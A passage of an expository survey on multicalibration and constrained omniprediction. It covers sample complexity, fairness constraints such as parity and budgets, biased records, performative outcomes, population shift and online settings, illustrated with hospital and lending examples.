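*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the last rate is unavoidable once the number of functions to check grows with 1/ε, even very slowly. In the hard case there are about 1/ε types of patient, with risk rising from one type to the next. A small set of groups is chosen so that any multicalibrated predictor must be accurate on nearly all the types, and each type takes about 1/ε² samples to learn. If the number of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks, 1/ε² samples are enough, because one can estimate the illness rate in every combination of groups.

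*Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) established the two middle rates. A randomized predictor can give the same patient a different prediction each time, which reduces the data needed. Hu and colleagues' predictor is a fixed function, so the rate for Theorem 4.4 is 1/ε^(8/3). Randomness makes no such difference for multicalibration. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) reached 1/ε³ with a fixed predictor, while the best earlier method for fixed predictors needed about 1/ε⁶.

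The group versions need more data. Hu and colleagues suggest training a predictor on each group separately and combining the results, so ten groups of equal size need about ten times as much data. The theorems also require errors of ε/6 or ε/15 rather than ε. At the rates above, this multiplies the sample size by about 120 for Theorem 4.4 and by 3,375 for Theorem 4.6, though a tighter proof might reduce these factors.

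A builder needs more samples when the comparison class C is rich, because it is usually impossible to check all its rules one by one. Builders instead usually call a training algorithm that finds the best rule for given data. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, showed that multicalibration then takes about d/ε³ samples, where d, the VC dimension, measures how rich the class is. With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, a builder needs about 100 million samples, compared with 2 million if they could check every rule. When d is at least about 1/ε, no method using a reasonable number of such calls can do substantially better.

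Unconstrained omniprediction is easier partly because it needs only a weak form of calibration. Noarov and Roth check whether predictions are right on average on either side of a cutoff, rather than at every prediction value. Hu and colleagues need full calibration for their proof because it must cover every possible way of assigning actions by group and prediction. But their theorems give only sufficient conditions, so these rates don't rule out an easier route to constrained omniprediction.

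### Does a constrained omnipredictor have to be accurate?

Without constraints, an omnipredictor's average prediction need not match the true rate, as Casacuberta, Reingold and colleagues proved in October 2026. In their simplest example, patients have several yes-or-no test results, all combinations are equally common, and a patient falls ill exactly when an odd number of tests are positive. Each rule in C uses a single test, which gives no information about the outcome. A constant prediction of 50% is therefore multicalibrated and an omnipredictor for convex, Lipschitz losses. Raising the prediction to 100% for everyone who will fall ill and leaving the others at 50% gives another omnipredictor, but its average prediction is 75% when the true rate is 50%.

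The proof uses the fact that moving a prediction toward the truth never makes the decision worse. For any fixed action, the expected loss plotted against the patient's true risk is a straight line. The lowest achievable loss at each risk forms a concave curve that lies on or below all these lines, and the line for the best action at a predicted risk q touches the curve at q. As q moves toward the true risk, the gap at the true risk between the chosen action's line and the curve shrinks or stays the same, so the expected loss never increases.

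This step fails under a budget. The following example and the argument after it are inferences from the definitions and appear in neither paper. Suppose a hospital can treat half its patients and wants to minimise absolute loss. Two equally common types of patient have true risks of 90% and 70%, but the predictor gives them 60% and 40%. The hospital treats the first type, for an average loss of 0.4. If the second prediction is corrected from 40% to 70%, the hospital treats the second type instead and its average loss rises to 0.6. Under a budget, whether a patient is treated depends on how the predictions compare, so correcting one prediction can make the decisions worse.

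Constraints that depend on outcomes cause a more direct problem. Suppose a hospital uses the predictor from the odd-number example and wants to miss as few cases as possible while treating at most 25% of the population unnecessarily. The predictions imply that only 25% of people are healthy, so treating everyone appears to meet the limit. In reality 50% are healthy, so treating everyone exceeds the limit by 25 percentage points. Treating patients with a positive first test would have met the limit exactly, and that rule is in C. The predictor is therefore an omnipredictor when there are no constraints, but not under this constraint.

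The same reasoning shows that the predictor needs some accuracy. Suppose the family of tasks includes every cap on unnecessary treatment and every cap on missed cases, and C contains "treat everyone" and "treat no one". Suppose also that the loss is zero, so only the constraint matters.

1. Collect all combinations of group and prediction where the predictions are too high. Set the cap on unnecessary treatment equal to the predicted share of healthy people there.
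2. Treating exactly these patients meets the cap in the simulation. By Definition 2.1 it can exceed the real cap by at most ε, so the predictions are too high by at most ε in total.
3. Do the same where the predictions are too low, with a cap on missed cases and these patients left untreated. The predictions are too low by at most ε in total.

The group calibration error is therefore at most 2ε. For such a family, the group calibration condition in Theorem 4.4 is necessary up to a constant factor. The argument doesn't apply to budget and parity constraints, which don't depend on outcomes, and it doesn't show that group multiaccuracy is necessary.

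Casacuberta and colleagues found a similar contrast without constraints. They also studied a stronger property, *loss outcome indistinguishability*, which requires the simulation to predict correctly how much better or worse the decisions are than each rule in C. Under mild conditions, this property does require a form of calibration and multiaccuracy. An unconstrained decision-maker can do well with a simulation that gets the losses wrong, as long as it leads to good actions, but one who uses the simulation to check a limit on missed cases needs the simulated number to be right.

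## What does the guarantee leave to decision-makers, and where does it stop?

A constrained omnipredictor works for whatever loss the decision-maker chooses, including a harmful one. The first version of Hu and colleagues' paper describes a lender whose loss function counts every loan that a protected group repays as a cost. Suppose the group has 100 applicants with an 80% chance of repaying and 100 with a 40% chance, and statistical parity requires the lender to accept half of them. The best rule for this loss is to lend to the 100 applicants least likely to repay, and a more accurate predictor would only make the lender better at finding them. The rule satisfies parity exactly, and on average 60 of the borrowers default.

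Reingold's undated slides, *Algorithmic Fairness & Loss Minimization*, give an older example of the same abuse. A burger restaurant that wants to keep a group away can advertise to the group's vegetarians.

### Keeping people in order within a group

Group constraints limit averages, so they don't determine which members of a group benefit. Hu and colleagues therefore consider whether the loss is rank-preserving, meaning that a larger loan to someone who would repay never increases the loss, and a larger loan to someone who would default never decreases it. Absolute and squared error are both rank-preserving, but the hostile lender's loss is not.

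A *rank-preserving rule* never gives a lower action to a person with a higher prediction in the same group. Hu and colleagues prove that if the loss is rank-preserving, then under certain constraints some rank-preserving rule is as good as any other rule based on group and prediction. The proof takes a rule that gets the order wrong for two prediction values and moves the higher actions to the people with the higher prediction. The swap has to leave the constraint's value unchanged, so it depends on what the constraint measures. For the 200 applicants above, it works out as follows:

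| | Loans at 80% | Loans at 40% | Repaid | Not repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 0 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Swap with the number of loans fixed | 100 | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| Swap with the number of repaid loans fixed | 50 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| Swap with the number of unpaid loans fixed | 100 | 67 | 107 | 60 |

Every swap is at least as good as the original rule under any rank-preserving loss, because it gives more loans to people who repay, fewer to people who default, or both.

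Lemma 5.3 covers the first kind of swap. It allows any number of constraints, as long as none depends on outcomes, so a hospital can combine a budget with parity. The rule must choose from a finite list of actions, but it may choose at random. The swap pools the actions assigned to two prediction values and gives the higher actions to the higher prediction. Each action occurs as often as before, so no constraint changes. The proof also needs a rank-preserving loss, which the lemma's statement doesn't mention.

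Lemma 5.2 covers graded actions, a convex rank-preserving loss and a single constraint per group of the form τ₁ + τ₂a + τ₃ay, where τ₂ and τ₃ must not have opposite signs. Equal opportunity fits this form if each group has a target for how many future repayers get loans. Simply swapping the actions of two prediction values could break this target, because the values imply different numbers of repayers. Instead, one value gets the other's action, and the other gets an intermediate action that restores the constraint.

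A limit on false positives has the form a − ay, whose coefficients have opposite signs, so Lemma 5.2 doesn't cover it. The last row of the table suggests that the lemma is stricter than necessary here. A loan to someone who repays with probability q uses up 1 − q of the limit, which is never negative, so the same kind of swap still works. Other constraints do need the sign condition. For example, if unpaid loans had to outnumber repaid ones by some margin (a constraint on a − 2ay), the lender could comply only by favouring the applicants with a 40% chance of repaying.

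Both lemmas assume that within each group the true repayment rate rises with the prediction. The builder can ensure this by merging prediction values that are rare or have nearly equal rates, which increases the accuracy error at most sixfold. Neither lemma covers equalized odds, or equal opportunity combined with a budget, because these put several constraints on each group, some of which depend on outcomes.

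Rank preservation also applies only within each group. In the earlier three-hospital example, the rule for budget and parity was rank-preserving, yet it left a sixth of group A's patients at 80% untreated while treating some of group B's at 20%.

### Accurate predictions from biased records

Reingold's general position is to learn as accurate a picture of the world as possible first, and then impose social aims on the decisions. The first version of the paper argues that this is useful even when the aims conflict with accuracy. In *Algorithmic Fairness, Loss Minimization and Outcome Indistinguishability*, Reingold (2024) calls this approach "Learn Now, Optimize Later". The loan example partly supports him, because a well-meaning lender with the same quota also needs to know who is likely to repay. Without that knowledge, the lender would accept more people who default.

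In his slides, Reingold makes the narrower claim that multicalibration addresses discrimination that the training data does not support, such as when a model neglects older patients because it fits younger ones more easily. Doctors sometimes mistake disease in older patients for signs of age, but some symptoms really are signs of age, so a blanket correction would also do harm. For other kinds of unfairness, Reingold suggests using multicalibrated predictions as a basis for affirmative action or as a criterion for rejecting the data.

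One objection is that the records may be wrong. Past discrimination can leave some groups out of the data or distort what it contains, and a model trained on such data perpetuates the bias. Reingold himself raises this objection in *Interview with Omer Reingold* (2024), published by IRIF, a computer science institute in Paris.

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are older and half younger, and 40% of each group have a disease, but doctors record only half of the cases among older patients. A predictor that matches the records perfectly assigns a 40% risk to younger patients and a 20% risk to older ones. If the hospital can treat half its patients, it treats all the younger ones and none of the older ones. It expects to leave 10% of all patients ill and untreated, but actually leaves 20%. If a parity constraint makes it treat half of each group instead, the expected figure rises to 15%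 while the real one stays at 20%. The hospital would wrongly conclude that parity leaves more ill patients untreated, and no calibration test on these records could reveal the mistake.

In reply, Reingold proposes supplementing the biased records with unbiased data. The hospital could screen a random sample of older patients, which would immediately reveal the predictor's 20-point error. He concedes that in some cases no method can correct the data, and says researchers should identify these cases to encourage new data collection. For example, a lender has no repayment records for people it turned down, so Reingold suggests lending to some of them as a calculated risk to learn whether they repay.

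This is a reasonable answer, but the theorems don't cover it. They guarantee good decisions relative to the outcomes in the data, so someone else has to check whether those outcomes are right.

### When decisions change outcomes

Hu and colleagues assume that a person's outcome doesn't depend on the action. For a preventive treatment, y must therefore indicate whether the patient would fall ill without it. Records from a hospital that already treats its high-risk patients don't show this, because some of those patients stayed healthy thanks to the treatment. Reingold told IRIF that predicting the effects of interventions is one of the field's next steps.

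*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) develops omnipredictors for this case. Its main example is a school system that predicts which students will drop out and then helps them. If the help works, the students graduate and the original predictions look wrong. The paper's predictor therefore takes the action as an input, so p(x, a) is the probability of the outcome if person x gets action a. The decision-maker uses these probabilities to compute the expected loss of each action and picks the action with the lowest expected loss.

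One of the paper's examples, with numbers and a story added here, shows why ordinary regression may not be enough. Suppose a school has two equally common types of student and two programmes, one suited to each type. Students graduate with probability 80% in the programme that suits them and 20% in the other. If the school assigns programmes at random, neither student type nor programme alone is correlated with graduation. A logistic regression with a separate term for each therefore predicts 50% for everybody, which doesn't help the school choose a programme for a student.

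Kim and Perdomo instead require simulated losses to match real ones, both for every rule in the comparison class and for the rules chosen using the predictor. They prove that such predictors exist for any class of bounded losses, and that the predictors' complexity doesn't depend on how complicated the true probabilities are. One predictor can serve opposite goals, such as making an outcome more likely and making it less likely.

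Learning such a predictor requires data from randomly assigned decisions, which a hospital may be unwilling to collect for a treatment it believes in. Kim and Perdomo leave learning from ordinary records as an open problem. Their algorithm also searches separately for each loss, so the builder needs to know the losses in advance. The framework doesn't include constraints, so a school with a limited number of places would face the same problem as the two clinics with a budget.

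Kim and Perdomo's model also excludes the effects of decisions on who is in the population. For example, refusing loans to a community can discourage its members from applying in future, as Reingold told IRIF.

### When the population changes

A hospital that uses a predictor trained elsewhere can adjust its decision rule to its own mix of patients, but it can't check whether the predictions are still accurate without data on outcomes. The earlier predictor that gave everyone a 40% risk was calibrated on a population where half the patients smoked. At a hospital where 80% smoke, if smokers and non-smokers each have the same risks as before, the true average risk is 58%.

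Multicalibration gives some protection when a predictor is used on a new population. Reingold's slides describe a result called universal adaptability, which concerns estimates of the average outcome in that population. It assumes that patients with the same record have the same risk at the old and new hospitals. The result uses a function that gives, for each kind of patient, the ratio of their frequency at the new hospital to their frequency at the old one. If the predictor is multicalibrated for a class that contains this function, its average prediction stays accurate at the new hospital, and the builder needs no data from there. In the example, the class would have to contain a function that distinguishes smokers from non-smokers.

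The slides also describe a practical example from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the Israeli health provider Clalit had too few cases to train a new predictor of complications. Clalit instead used multicalibration to adjust an existing predictor for respiratory illness to match group statistics from China. Reingold calls the result "quite successful" in retrospect.

*Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) proves a guarantee for decisions that covers many losses and many subpopulations at once. The subpopulations may overlap, but the builder must specify them before training. Within a subpopulation that makes up a share P of the training population, the decision-maker's average loss is at most ε/√P above that of the best rule in the comparison class. With ε = 0.01 and P = 1%, the excess is at most 0.1, whereas a guarantee of ε for the whole population would allow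 an excess of up to 1 within that subpopulation.

Balakrishnan and colleagues need on the order of 1/ε³ samples for a fixed predictor and 1/ε² for a randomized one. Both numbers grow only logarithmically with the number of subpopulations and comparison rules. Like Noarov and Roth, they need less data because they use cutoffs instead of full calibration.

A clinic benefits from panprediction if its patients form one of the listed subpopulations. It gets no guarantee if its patients come from outside the training population, or if their risks differ from those of training patients with the same records. Panprediction also doesn't handle constraints. Under Hu and colleagues' theorems, the guarantee for constrained decisions holds in a new population if the predictor satisfies the group accuracy conditions there too, which is more than panprediction provides.

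### When decisions come one at a time

The online setting drops the assumption of a fixed population. *Omniprediction with Long-Term Constraints* (Bechavod, Lu and Roth, 2026) is the conference version of the 2025 preprint on forecasters and adversaries described earlier. A typical decision-maker might be a factory that sees a forecast of electricity prices every day and can buy power, charge or discharge a battery, or shut down. Each decision-maker's utility must be linear in the outcome, which may be a list of numbers rather than a yes-or-no event.

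*Regret* is the total utility of the best benchmark action minus the total utility the decision-maker obtained. With T rounds and |A| actions, every decision-maker's regret is at most about |A|√T, up to logarithmic factors. The total violation stays on the order of |A|, so average regret and average violation per round both shrink to zero as T grows.

The online benchmark is much weaker than the one in the 2023 paper. Hu and colleagues compare decisions with rules that treat different people differently and satisfy the constraints on average. The online benchmark is a single action that satisfies the constraints in every round. Suppose a clinic decides each day whether to treat one patient, and wants to treat at most 30% of patients over the year. If a is 1 for treating and 0 for not treating, the constraint on each round is a − 0.3 ≤ 0, which treating always violates. The clinic drops that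 action after the first day, and the benchmark is never to treat anyone.

The weakness is partly unavoidable. Bechavod and colleagues cite a 2009 result by Mannor and others that, against an adversary, no method can compete with the best action that satisfies the constraints only on average over time. They offer a slightly richer benchmark that includes actions satisfying the constraints in expectation in each round. Under this benchmark, the decision-maker drops an action only after its total violation passes a threshold, and the total violation can grow like √T.

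If conditions change, there may be no action that is feasible in every round. *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (Bechavod, Lu and Roth, 2025) therefore uses a benchmark that can switch actions from time to time. Decision-makers no longer have to remember which actions have failed. In each round they discard the actions that would violate a constraint if the forecast were correct, and choose the best remaining action.

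The guarantee holds if the forecast errors nearly cancel over two kinds of rounds: those in which a given decision-maker takes a given action, and those in which the forecast implies that a given action would violate a constraint. The first condition keeps violations small, because decision-makers only take actions that look feasible, and the forecasts are nearly right on average over the rounds in which they take them. The second ensures that good actions rarely look infeasible. To rule out an action that satisfies a constraint with a margin λ, the forecast must be wrong by an amount proportional to λ, and this can't happen often if the errors have to nearly cancel.

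| | Benchmark | When it must satisfy the constraints | Regret | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Best rule in C | On average over the population | ε per person | ε per person |
| Online, fixed benchmark | Best single action | In every round | \|A\|√T | \|A\| |
| Online, changing benchmark | Sequence with few switches | In every round, with a margin | √T | √T |
| Online, changing benchmark | Sequence with few switches | In every round, no margin | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |

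The online bounds leave out logarithmic factors, and the last two rows also leave out the number of actions and constraints. Over 10,000 rounds, a bound of √T is 0.01 per round and a bound of T^(2/3) is about 0.05. The proof gives √T for a margin of T^(−1/4), so the margin has to be about 0.1 here. The paper also mentions a smaller margin of 1/√T, but its bounds don't give √T for that margin. Each switch starts a new stretch with its own regret, so with k switches the regret grows like √((k + 1)T). With 24 switches in 10,000 rounds, it is back up to 0.05 per round.

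Without a margin, decision-makers must accept actions with a small predicted violation η. The bound is then about 1/η² + ηT, which is smallest when η is around T^(−1/3). The changing benchmark also requires constraints that are linear in the outcome, whereas the earlier method allows constraints of any form. The forecaster still needs every decision-maker's utility and constraints. The clinic with a 30% budget is no better off, because "treat" still violates its constraint in every round.

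### When decision-makers share a stock

All these guarantees apply to each decision-maker separately. Suppose two clinics, each with 200 patients, share a stock of 100 courses of treatment. If each enters a limit of 100 courses, each gets a nearly optimal rule that respects that limit, but together they order 200 courses.

They could divide the stock equally, but this may waste much of it. Say the loss counts untreated illness, and the patients have these risks:

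| | Patients at 90% | Patients at 10% | Treated under an equal split | Treated under a joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 80 | 120 | 50 at 90% | 80 at 90% |
| Clinic B | 20 | 180 | 20 at 90%, 30 at 10% | 20 at 90% |
| Future cases treated | | | 66 | 90 |

With an equal split, clinic B uses 30 courses on patients with a 10% risk while 30 of clinic A's patients with a 90% risk go without. The predictions are perfect and both clinics choose optimally within their limits, yet 24 more cases go untreated than necessary.

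The clinics could solve Hu and colleagues' program once for all 400 patients, with a single budget. They could also agree on a penalty per course, like the earlier penalty per treatment. If it were set anywhere between a 10% and a 90% risk of untreated illness, they would together use exactly 100 courses. But the right penalty again depends on all the patients, and if the clinics' losses differ, they must also agree on how to weigh one clinic's losses against the other's. Reingold told IRIF that a similar problem, in which universities choose students at the same time, is one of the field's open challenges.
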